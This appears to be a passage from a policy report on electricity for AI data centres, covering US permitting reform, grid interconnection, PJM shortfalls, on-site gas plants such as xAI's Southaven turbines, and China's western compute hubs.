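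The Environmental Integrity Project's *“Permitting Reform” Bill Will Boost Pollution and Data Center Development* (2026) predicts more data centres, more gas plants and more climate pollution. If gas plants supplied all 190 TWh of electricity that the American chips of 2027 might use each year, they would emit about 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1.5% of current US energy emissions. BAAJA would cause only part of that, because companies were already building gas plants without it.

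New power lines could offset some of the increase by connecting more wind and solar farms. Even Bookbinder thinks the law significantly improves federal transmission policy. Camacho and colleagues reply that these benefits are distant and uncertain, while the harm starts immediately. In their reading, emissions stay roughly at today's level in the worst case of the most favourable modelling, which doesn't count emissions from additional gas exports. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends some of the exemptions, such as those for replacing the wires on existing power lines, as modest.

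Tribal groups fear losing influence over projects that affect sacred sites, and several still opposed the bill after changes meant to reassure them. The law professors also complained that Congress held no hearing and gave the public about two days to read a 494-page amendment before a key vote. Supporters argued that Trump might not sign a version written by the next Congress. That may explain the hurry, but the provisions could still be poorly drafted, and unclear wording could lead to years of litigation.

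### One site under the old and new rules

Suppose a developer applies in January 2027 to build a 1 GW data centre on leased federal land. The site needs a full environmental impact statement. Construction takes two years, Anthropic's upper estimate for a site of this kind. The other permits proceed during the review, and the site gets power on time.

| | Review at the 2010–2018 average | Two-year review, old lawsuit rules | Two-year review, BAAJA |
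|---|---|---|---|
| Review ends | July 2031 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Deadline to sue | July 2037 | January 2035 | June 2029 |
| Site opens if nobody sues | July 2033 | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Site opens if a court stops work for a year | July 2034 | January 2032 | Courts can no longer stop work over a flawed review |

Most of the improvement comes from finishing the review in two years, which Congress had already required in 2023. If agencies meet that deadline anyway and nobody sues, the site opens no sooner under BAAJA. BAAJA still removes the risk of a court-ordered stoppage, and it ends the threat of new NEPA suits 19 months before the site opens. Under the old rules, that threat could have lasted until four years after the opening.

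The same data centre on private land, with no wetlands and a one-year air permit, would open in January 2030 under all three sets of rules. If the EPA allowed the developer to put up the buildings before the air permit was issued, the site could open some months earlier. Federal land is therefore faster only if zoning would delay the private site by more than a year, or if the agency has done enough of the review in advance to finish the rest in less than a year. None of these sites would open in time to house the chips American companies expect to receive in 2027.

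## Connecting a data centre to the US grid

A data centre that has all its permits still needs a utility to connect it to the grid. Dominion Energy, a utility serving northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new sites there could wait up to seven years. Many accounts of these delays quote waiting times from the separate queue for power plants that would sell electricity to the grid. A data centre joins that queue only if it also builds a plant that exports power.

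### How a large user gets connected

The developer sends the local utility a request that gives the site, the most power it will need and when it wants each block of that power. The utility usually asks for a deposit to cover the cost of studying the request, and often for proof that the developer controls the land.

Engineers then simulate the grid with the new demand added, typically for conditions on the hottest and coldest days of the year. They remove each major line and transformer from the model in turn, because the grid has to keep working if any one of them fails. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 800 MW, supply an area that uses 500 MW at its peak. A 1,000 MW data centre would raise the total to 1,500 MW, which the two lines could carry together. If one failed, the other would be 700 MW short. The utility can therefore guarantee the data centre only 300 MW until it builds another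 line.

The study results in a list of upgrades, such as a new substation or heavier wires. The developer and the utility then sign a contract that states how much power the utility will deliver and when, and what the developer owes if it leaves or uses less than it reserved. The utility then orders equipment, builds and tests the upgrades, and starts supplying power to the site, often in stages.

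In the PJM region, the utilities handle these requests and PJM plans the wider network. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, criticised PJM's rules in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) for lacking an application process and study procedures for large users. A developer comparing sites in Ohio and Virginia may therefore face quite different steps.

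### The separate queue for power plants

At the end of 2025, proposed power plants and batteries totalling 2,061 GW were waiting to connect, more than one and a half times the capacity of all large plants now operating in the United States. The figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 update, as reported by the American Public Power Association.

Most of these plants will never be built. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. More than 40% of projects that sign a connection agreement later withdraw. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to reach an agreement, and the median time to start operating was more than five years in the regions with data.

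The queue has been shrinking since it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW in 2023. That year FERC told grid operators to study plants in groups instead of one by one, require deposits, and penalize withdrawals. California's queue has since halved, from 363 GW to 182 GW, according to S&P Global (2026). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) put the national total at 1,919 GW in June and the median time to operation at 4.8 years. Engineers waste less time on plants that nobody will build when the queue is shorter, although a shorter queue doesn't add electricity by itself.

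These waits affect data centres indirectly, by limiting how much electricity a region has to sell. A utility with spare generating and transmission capacity can connect a data centre without waiting for any project in the queue.

### Why connections are slow

Developers often apply to several utilities because they don't know which can serve them first. A company that asks each of five utilities for 500 MW but plans to build only one data centre adds 2.5 GW to total requests. Engineers have to study all five requests, and each withdrawal can force them to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue. Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half once applicants had to commit money.

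Building new power lines takes much longer than completing studies. Late transmission upgrades have already reduced how much electricity parts of the mid-Atlantic can import, including Dominion's area of Virginia, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Utilities can sometimes carry more power on existing routes by hanging better wires on the same towers, or by using sensors that show when cool or windy weather lets a line carry more. FERC now wants grid operators to consider such technologies and explain any rejection, according to the law firm White & Case.

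The other long wait is for electrical equipment, including transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear, which contains the breakers that cut off a faulty circuit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. At that pace, a transformer ordered today would arrive in mid-2029. The average American data centre takes 24 months from approval to running chips, so a developer or utility that waits for approval before ordering may end up with a finished building and no power. Large companies avoid this by reserving factory slots years ahead, which probably makes the wait longer for everyone else.

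Wood Mackenzie estimated that American demand for power transformers would exceed supply by 30% in 2025, and that imports met about 80% of demand. The largest units come mostly from countries such as South Korea and Mexico. But imports of high-power transformers from China have risen several-fold since 2022, and Chinese factories also supply switchgear and batteries. The United States has only one producer of the special steel used in transformer cores, and China is the world's largest producer.

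The American effort to build more compute than China therefore depends partly on Chinese electrical equipment. Barring that equipment would reduce US exposure to sabotage or a Chinese export ban, but it would lengthen the wait for equipment until factories elsewhere expanded.

### PJM's shortage of power plants

PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its capacity auctions have raised household bills there. For each auction, PJM sets a target reserve margin so that it expects a shortage about once in ten years.

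| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $270 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The last auction, in July 2026, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs (PJM, 2026). With a reserve margin of 14.7%, PJM would have less spare capacity if several plants broke down in a heatwave, though blackouts aren't certain.

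An elevenfold price rise has so far attracted very little new supply. New plants and improvements to old ones contributed 525 MW in the last auction. PJM needs about 0.94 MW of dependable capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so 525 MW would cover about 560 MW of new demand, just over half of what a 1 GW data centre would need.

This is partly because PJM held the auction only 23 months before the plants had to be ready, when it normally allows more than three years, and few developers can build a gas plant that fast. PJM also capped the price in the last three auctions at the request of state governors, and it acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment.

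Under its new group process, PJM has begun studying 715 proposed plants with a combined capacity of more than 200 GW (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). It also has a fast track for up to ten projects a year, each of at least 250 MW and able to open within three years (Howland, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*, 2026). Ten plants of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW a year. In its report on the previous auction, PJM conceded that a faster queue can't make up for the time it takes to permit and build a plant.

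PJM therefore planned an emergency purchase of new capacity for September. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then cut their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of about 6,800 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

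Some of the nine-tenths of expected data centres dropped from the forecast were probably duplicates, but others may have been real projects that were delayed. A utility would lower its forecast for 2028, for example, if a project could not get a transformer until 2029. Either way, a forecast that can change this much within months is a weak basis for deciding how many power plants a region needs.

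### Federal rules for large users

FERC has authority over interstate transmission, while states regulate local wires and sales to customers. A data centre that connects directly to a high-voltage line involves both FERC and the state.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large users. One of his proposals was a 60-day study for users that agree to cut their consumption on request or run their own generators, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. Enchanted Rock sells on-site generators, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

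On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, instead of writing a national rule itself. The law firm Willkie (2026) thinks this makes FERC less vulnerable to lawsuits. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) describe the result as less than the administration wanted.

The order to PJM suggests treating any new commercial or industrial site of 50 MW or more as a large user if it connects above 69 kilovolts. FERC told PJM to address several gaps:

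- how large users apply, how PJM and the utilities study them, and what they must do once connected
- how much the necessary upgrades cost, with a standard agreement to recover the money
- what service to offer users that can sometimes reduce their demand
- how to treat a new power plant close to a large user, generally within two substations

The reforms will mostly help future projects, since FERC asked PJM not to disrupt deals that developers and utilities have already made.

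PJM had meanwhile proposed its own response to the shortage of plants, which would let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be cut off first when electricity ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate against some customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision leaves the question largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026), and PJM's members could adopt up to 14 different policies.

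RTO Insider reports that FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the power to reject large users. So PJM has no clear authority to turn away a data centre because there are too few power plants to supply it, and it lost most of its plan to cut one off before other users.

On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could avoid some unnecessary construction. A 1 GW power plant might need a new line to carry its output away, and a 1 GW data centre next door might need another to bring power in, but together they may need neither. FERC still has to rule on the proposals, and a one-year review would not shorten the wait for transformers.

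### Data centres beside power plants

Some developers want to put a data centre beside a power plant and take electricity directly from it, an arrangement called co-location. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for this unreasonable and ordered it to offer three new kinds of service alongside the standard one, as the legal publisher Mondaq describes. For a 1 GW data centre next to an 800 MW plant, the choices would work roughly as follows:

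| Service | What the data centre gets from the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard network service | Firm supply for the full 1 GW, after the necessary upgrades |
| Interim non-firm service | Supply that PJM can interrupt until the upgrades are finished |
| Firm contract demand | A guaranteed 200 MW, with PJM planning only for that amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | An agreed amount when the grid has room for it |

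The interim service could save the most time. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that a site on standard service would probably have to wait for every upgrade. In the example with two 800 MW lines, a site on interim service could draw its full 1 GW while both lines worked and drop to 300 MW if one failed at the peak.

FERC also simplified the plant studies. If a 1,000 MW plant supplies 900 MW to a data centre on its site, PJM only needs to study the 100 MW that reaches the grid, according to another Mondaq article. In June 2026 FERC settled terms for the three services but sent parts of PJM's filing back for more work (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

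Co-location, which means building a data centre next to a power plant, reduces the need for new power lines but does not necessarily add electricity. If a data centre takes 900 MW from an old 1,000 MW nuclear plant that used to supply the public, other customers lose that power and the region needs to replace it. A new plant avoids this problem but takes years to build.

### How Texas differs

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that covers most of Texas and has few links to its neighbours, so it is largely outside FERC's authority. The Texas legislature could therefore settle by law the issues that PJM has been arguing about with FERC and the states.

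Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control their site and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. Large users that connect after 2025 must also be able to switch off when ERCOT orders it in an emergency.

The law did not immediately stop speculative requests. A $100,000 fee is unlikely to deter a developer planning a $14 billion building. ERCOT had 226 GW of large-user requests in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*. That is more than two and a half times ERCOT's peak demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

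Texas has no capacity auction, so it has no equivalent of PJM's 6,831 MW shortfall. Its plants earn money mainly from selling electricity, whose price can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is tight. Investors have a strong incentive to build plants for those hours, but nobody promises years in advance that there will be enough of them. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down gas wells and power stations, and more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power.

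Texas connects plants faster. Those that reached construction in 2025 had taken an average of 2.9 years, the shortest of any region, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. ERCOT mainly studies a plant's local connection, then tells the plant to produce less when the lines are full. PJM usually checks in advance that a plant's output can reach customers at peak times, and makes the developer wait for any upgrades. According to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, the Texas method saves about two years, and a bill would make other grid operators offer it. Developers would connect sooner but risk sometimes being unable to sell any power.

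Texas has stricter rules on co-location than its reputation suggests. In July 2026 the state's utility commission let Crusoe, a data-centre developer, connect a second 260 MW site through the Goodnight wind farm's grid connection, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. In an emergency both sites have to shut down, which removes 525.5 MW of demand to free at most 265.5 MW of wind power. Crusoe objected to the mismatch, but the commission answered that if only one site shut down, the other could still use the wind farm's output.

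Texas is probably the better choice for a data centre that can tolerate interruptions, because it has one set of rules and new power plants come online sooner there. The difference may be smaller for a data centre that needs guaranteed power, since it would still have to wait for lines and transformers in either region.

### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible demand American grids could absorb. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids, which together serve about 95% of American peak demand. For each grid, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks as the most it could supply. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut it whenever the total exceeded the limit. They raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would have used in a year.

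The last three columns apply their results to a site drawing 1 GW all year, or 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

| Energy given up | New load that fits nationwide | Hours with some cut | Average cut in those hours | Energy lost | Equivalent full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 26% | 22 GWh | 22 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 25% | 44 GWh | 44 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 24% | 88 GWh | 88 hours |

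At the lowest level, the average cut lasts 1.7 hours. A site with 2 million H100e would lose 0.25% of its computing over the year, equivalent to leaving 5,000 H100e idle all year. If a full year's delay costs a 1 GW site about $5.4 billion, as the cost-of-delay estimate implies, losing 0.25% of a year's operation costs roughly $14 million. An owner should readily accept that loss to open even a month earlier.

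The site could pause training runs, send requests to another data centre or use batteries. It could also run its backup generators, if its air permit allows this when there is no blackout. If the generators can together supply the full 1 GW, each would run for 22 hours to produce 22 GWh. That is within the 50-hour limit that keeps many sites out of the strictest permitting category. At the 1% level, each would run for 88 hours and exceed the limit.

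Later work supports the idea on a small scale. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed performance limits, a far smaller reduction than cutting 250 MW at a gigawatt site. Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton's ZERO Lab later modelled the power lines around six possible sites in PJM, which the Duke study had not done. They found that flexible data centres with their own backup capacity could connect three to five years sooner.

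The Duke estimate is best read as an upper limit. It leaves out transmission bottlenecks, which may keep electricity from reaching a particular site even when the region has enough power plants. It also assumes that a grid can supply its past peak at any time in the same season, although plants close for good or shut for maintenance. New factories and electric cars will use some of the same spare capacity. The average cut is short, but a severe cold spell can last for days, longer than most batteries can supply power.

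Grid operators also need to know that the cuts will happen. A data centre that connects as a flexible user and then refuses to reduce demand during a heatwave could cause the shortage that the arrangement was meant to prevent. Texas requires equipment that allows disconnection. In PJM, after FERC's October decision, making sure the cuts happen is mostly up to states and utilities.

Norris and colleagues found that PJM could take on about 18 GW of new load, more than any other region, if that load cut its annual electricity use by 0.5%. PJM forecast that data centres would add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Even if data centres could use all 18 GW, the other 12 GW would need new power plants, on the grid or at the data centres.

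## Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power plant can open without waiting for the utility to build new lines. In March 2026, 2 GW of on-site gas generation was running at data centres worldwide, and developers planned about 114 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States.

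### Bridges and permanent plants

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. A pipeline brings the gas to turbines or engines, which drive generators, and a substation on the site passes the electricity to the servers.

A bridge plant runs until the grid connection is ready. Its owner can then keep it as backup or move it to the next site, so rented generators on trailers work well. A permanent plant is the main power supply for the life of the data centre, which makes fuel efficiency and pollution controls more important. Some sites have both their own plant and a grid connection, so they can switch to their own power when grid supply is short.

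A site with no grid connection needs spare generators. If three 500 MW turbines supply a 1 GW data centre, it can lose any one of them and keep running, but the owner must buy 50% more capacity than the data centre needs. With 5 MW engines, ten or twenty spares might be enough, which is only 5–10% extra. Such a site usually needs batteries too, because thousands of chips can start or stop work together, changing demand faster than most generators can adjust.

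### Comparing the options

Combined-cycle plants are the most efficient gas plants. They use a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, burn more gas per megawatt-hour than combined-cycle plants but are smaller and arrive largely assembled. Gas engines work like very large car engines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide.

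| Option | Wait for power | Rough cost per MWh | Reliability | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbines | Up to 7 years | $65–85 | High, but each failure is large | Major air permit |
| Aeroderivative and other small turbines | Months if rented, 1–3 years if new | $75–100 | High with a few spares | Air permit, with a legal dispute over trailers |
| Gas engines | 1–2 years | $70–95 | High, since each unit is small | Air permit |
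| Fuel cells | Under a year for some orders | $100–130 | High | Usually simpler air permit |
| Solar and batteries with gas backup | 1–2 years | $90–130 | Depends on the backup in cloudy weeks | Land-use approval, air permit for the backup |
| Restarted reactor | 3–4 years | $110–115 | Very high between refuellings | Federal nuclear approval |
| New reactor | 2030s | $140–220 | High once the design matures | Full federal licence |

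The gas and fuel-cell costs are rough calculations for plants running at 80% of capacity, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units and a yearly capital charge of 12%. Capital costs are $2,500 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants, $1,800 for small turbines and engines, and $4,000 for fuel cells. Renting costs more. The solar and nuclear figures are typical of published estimates.

Solar panels are quick to install but need a lot of land. A 1 GW data centre running at an average of 80% of capacity would need about 3.3 GW of panels, assuming a 24% capacity factor. The panels would cover about 20,000 acres, and the site would also need enough batteries to last through the night.

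Nuclear restarts are too few to make much difference. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* lists three candidates: Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW, due in 2028 under a deal with Microsoft), Palisades in Michigan (800 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW). Owners have dismantled too much of the other closed reactors to restart them. The three candidates total 2.2 GW, most of which would reach data centres through the grid. CSIS expects the first new small reactors around 2030, but no significant power from them until the mid-2030s.

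### What electricity adds to the cost of computing

A site with 1 GW of server power and Nvidia's GB200 generation of chips has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. At Epoch AI's prices, the computing hardware costs $30 billion and everything else costs $14 billion. If the owner recovers the hardware cost over five years and the rest over fifteen, with a 10% annual return, capital costs are $9.8 billion a year, or 93 cents an hour per H100 equivalent. The site uses 8.4 TWh a year, assuming a PUE of 1.2 and an average load of 80%.

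| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly electricity bill | Electricity per H100e-hour | Total per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (roughly the US industrial average) | $0.67 billion | 6 cents | $0.99 |
| $160 | $1.35 billion | 13 cents | $1.06 |
| $240 | $2.02 billion | 19 cents | $1.12 |

Doubling the price of electricity therefore raises the cost of computing by 6 or 7%. The increase would be about 8% if the hardware lasted eight years, and slightly smaller if the total cost included staff and maintenance.

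Electricity is an even smaller share of revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, while its electricity would cost less than $5 million a month at $80 per megawatt-hour. In their model, if a site runs on turbines until it gets grid power, a doubling of turbine prices costs it $168 million over its life, and a doubling of gas prices costs it only $20 million. Opening three months late costs $178 million, so paying double for turbines is slightly better for a developer than waiting three months for cheaper ones.

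### The turbine backlog

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. CSIS reported in 2025 that their order books stretched past 2028, so a turbine ordered then was unlikely to produce power before 2030. Waits for combined-cycle turbines have grown to as long as seven years, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy and data-centre projects.

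At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had about 80 GW of turbine orders and factory reservations. It planned to raise output to 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Even at 24 GW a year, clearing the queue would take more than three years, and many of those turbines are for other countries. Mitsubishi planned to double its capacity over two years, and Siemens Energy was also expanding.

Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about building new turbine factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts much longer than the present shortage. American companies installed over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, and then orders collapsed.

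The backlog for large turbines has pushed data-centre developers towards smaller machines, whose makers are expanding too. Caterpillar planned to make two and a half times as much turbine capacity in 2030 as in 2024 and to double its output of large engines. Bloom Energy, the main fuel-cell maker, planned to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Bloom now accounts for 14% of the planned on-site capacity in Cleanview's data, largely because of one deal with Oracle in New Mexico.

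### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a group of giant data centres for OpenAI. Crusoe is building the first of them in Abilene, Texas.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Construction starts |
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies to build a 360 MW gas plant, and Texas approves it six days later |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders ten GE Vernova turbines |
| June 2025 | The first GB200 racks arrive, and Crusoe orders 19 more turbines |
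| September 2025 | The first 200 MW phase starts operating |
| December 2025 | About 100,000 GB200s are running |

The first phase took fifteen months, which was very fast, though it finished a few months later than planned. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene Texas data center campus* gave the target as the first half of 2025.

The gas plant probably contributed little to this speed. The site already had a 200 MW grid substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which Epoch AI judged sufficient for the first two buildings. When those buildings opened, five of the gas turbines were in place and five were still under construction.

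On-site gas matters more for the other six buildings, which will bring the campus to 1.2 GW. They needed power before a second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, was ready. The campus now uses both gas and grid power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

A nearby site in Shackelford County will be a better test of whether a very large data centre can open quickly without the grid. Its developer, Vantage, plans 2 GW of data centres and up to 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW. In satellite images from April 2026, Cleanview saw five buildings under construction but no generating equipment. Vantage had promised the first building for late 2026.

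### Colossus and the temporary turbines

xAI, now part of SpaceX, started its Colossus data centre in Memphis in September 2024, using gas turbines for which it had not yet applied for air permits. It eventually had 35 of them. A 150 MW grid connection arrived in May 2025, but xAI wanted to keep some turbines. That July the county health department allowed it to run 15, with a total of 247 MW, through 2027. The permit limits several pollutants, according to Particle.news' *xAI wins permit to operate gas turbines at Memphis supercomputer site*.

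The company then did the same on a much larger scale for Colossus 2, another Memphis data centre. It put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, signed on 30 July 2026, lists each turbine's arrival date, expected output and retirement date.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Expected output |
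|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 505 MW |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW |
| After 31 December 2026 (scheduled) | 42 | 1,197 MW |
| After 14 July 2027 (scheduled) | 0 | 0 |

The first 18 turbines arrived within a month. Few other sources could have supplied 364 MW that quickly.

Mississippi told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits, because they would stay on trailers and each would leave within twelve months. The limit applied to individual turbines, so xAI could run a large power plant on the site for almost two years by bringing in new ones.

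In March 2026, after about seven months of review, the state issued a permit for a permanent 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant. Supply-chain problems then delayed some of those turbines, so the July order let 13 temporary ones stay beyond twelve months, three of them for seventeen months. The order also barred xAI from adding more temporary turbines and declared that the company had not broken Mississippi's permitting rules.

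The civil rights group NAACP disagreed and sued xAI in federal court in April. The Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to end the case. xAI warned that a sudden loss of power would largely stop its chatbot Grok from working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The company later told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

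Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt on 19 October and xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October. She held that the plant is not a "mobile source" under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and that the state's earlier advice did not bind the court (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling allows the case to continue but does not order xAI to switch off any turbines.

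Fines alone might not deter a company in xAI's position. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint, the total would be $3.4 million a day. The complaint gives those turbines' capacity as 495 MW, and data centres using that much power would earn about $33 million a day, based on the revenue Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. The NAACP alleges more than one kind of violation, so the fines could be several times higher, but an order to stop the turbines would still cost xAI far more.

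Under the schedule, the last temporary turbine would be gone by mid-July 2027, perhaps before the case ends. The October ruling may matter more to other developers, who can no longer assume that putting a turbine on a trailer exempts it from needing a permit. The EPA's discussion of trailer-mounted turbines in a January 2026 rule also seems to contradict the government's position in the case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

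### The health evidence

The NAACP's lawyers say the first 27 Southaven turbines, which are half a mile from the nearest homes, could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year (Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*). Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

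Opponents also commissioned a study of the permanent plant. It estimated health damages of $30–44 million a year from premature deaths, asthma, heart attacks and other illness, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). If the plant runs at 80% of capacity, that is about $4–5 per megawatt-hour. This is small compared with the value of the computing, but the people harmed don't receive that value.

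Evidence more favourable to xAI comes mostly from the original Memphis site. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled 15 turbines at the mayor's request and found no threat to local air quality if xAI's figures were accurate (The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality*). Researchers at the same university later found that pollution had worsened only slightly since the data centre opened (AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*).

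A University of Tennessee analysis of satellite data for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by 3%, while peak levels around the site had risen by 79%. A small average increase can therefore hide much larger ones close to the turbines. None of these three studies covers the 69 turbines in Southaven, so people living there can take little reassurance from them.

### How far on-site power can grow

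In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 US data-centre sites planning to generate 56 GW on site, about 30% of all planned US data-centre capacity. An update by Thomas in the same report raised the count to 59 sites and about 90 GW. S&P Global's figure is much higher, at 186 GW, but it covers all of North America and counts a site's whole capacity even if on-site generators will supply only part of it.

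Developers will probably build much less than they have announced. Enverus forecasts that on-site plants will serve 22.5 GW of new American data centres from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the total (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* estimates that on-site capacity will reach 13 GW by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant is on time, and perhaps only 5 GW if many are late. Even 13 GW is less than half of the 27 GW that American companies may need for the chips they receive in 2027.

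Air permits could hold back growth outside a few states. Texas approved Abilene's gas plant in six days, while Mississippi took seven months over Southaven's. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with compute depend on that plant. Five states already account for 83% of proposed on-site capacity, so a policy change in Texas alone could affect much of it.

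Gas supply is more of a local problem than a national one. Running 22.5 GW of small turbines at 80% of capacity would use about 4% of current US gas production. But a site needs a pipeline with spare capacity, and a developer that has to wait for a new pipeline may lose much of the time it hoped to save by avoiding the grid.

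## Judging how far Chinese electricity makes up for weaker chips

American developers have chips but cannot get grid power soon enough, so they buy scarce gas turbines. Chinese developers mostly have power but not enough chips. Elon Musk has predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it is adding generating capacity so quickly (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). For that to happen soon, China would have to use plentiful power to make up for its chips, which are weaker and use more electricity for the same work.

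### Moving the computing to the power

In February 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to build data centres in regions with spare renewable power and cool weather. ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) traces its history. At the time, 80% of China's compute was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to the ChinaTalk article *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. Four of the programme's eight hubs are in remote regions (Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou), and the other four are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu–Chongqing. Under the plan, the remote hubs take work that tolerates delay, such as storage and model training, and eastern sites handle work that needs an instant response.

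The best-known hub city is Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, 350 km from Beijing. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data-centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The network delay to Beijing is only 4 milliseconds, and an average temperature of 4.3°C reduces the need for cooling. Internet data services in the city used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, which is an average power draw of about 0.9 GW.

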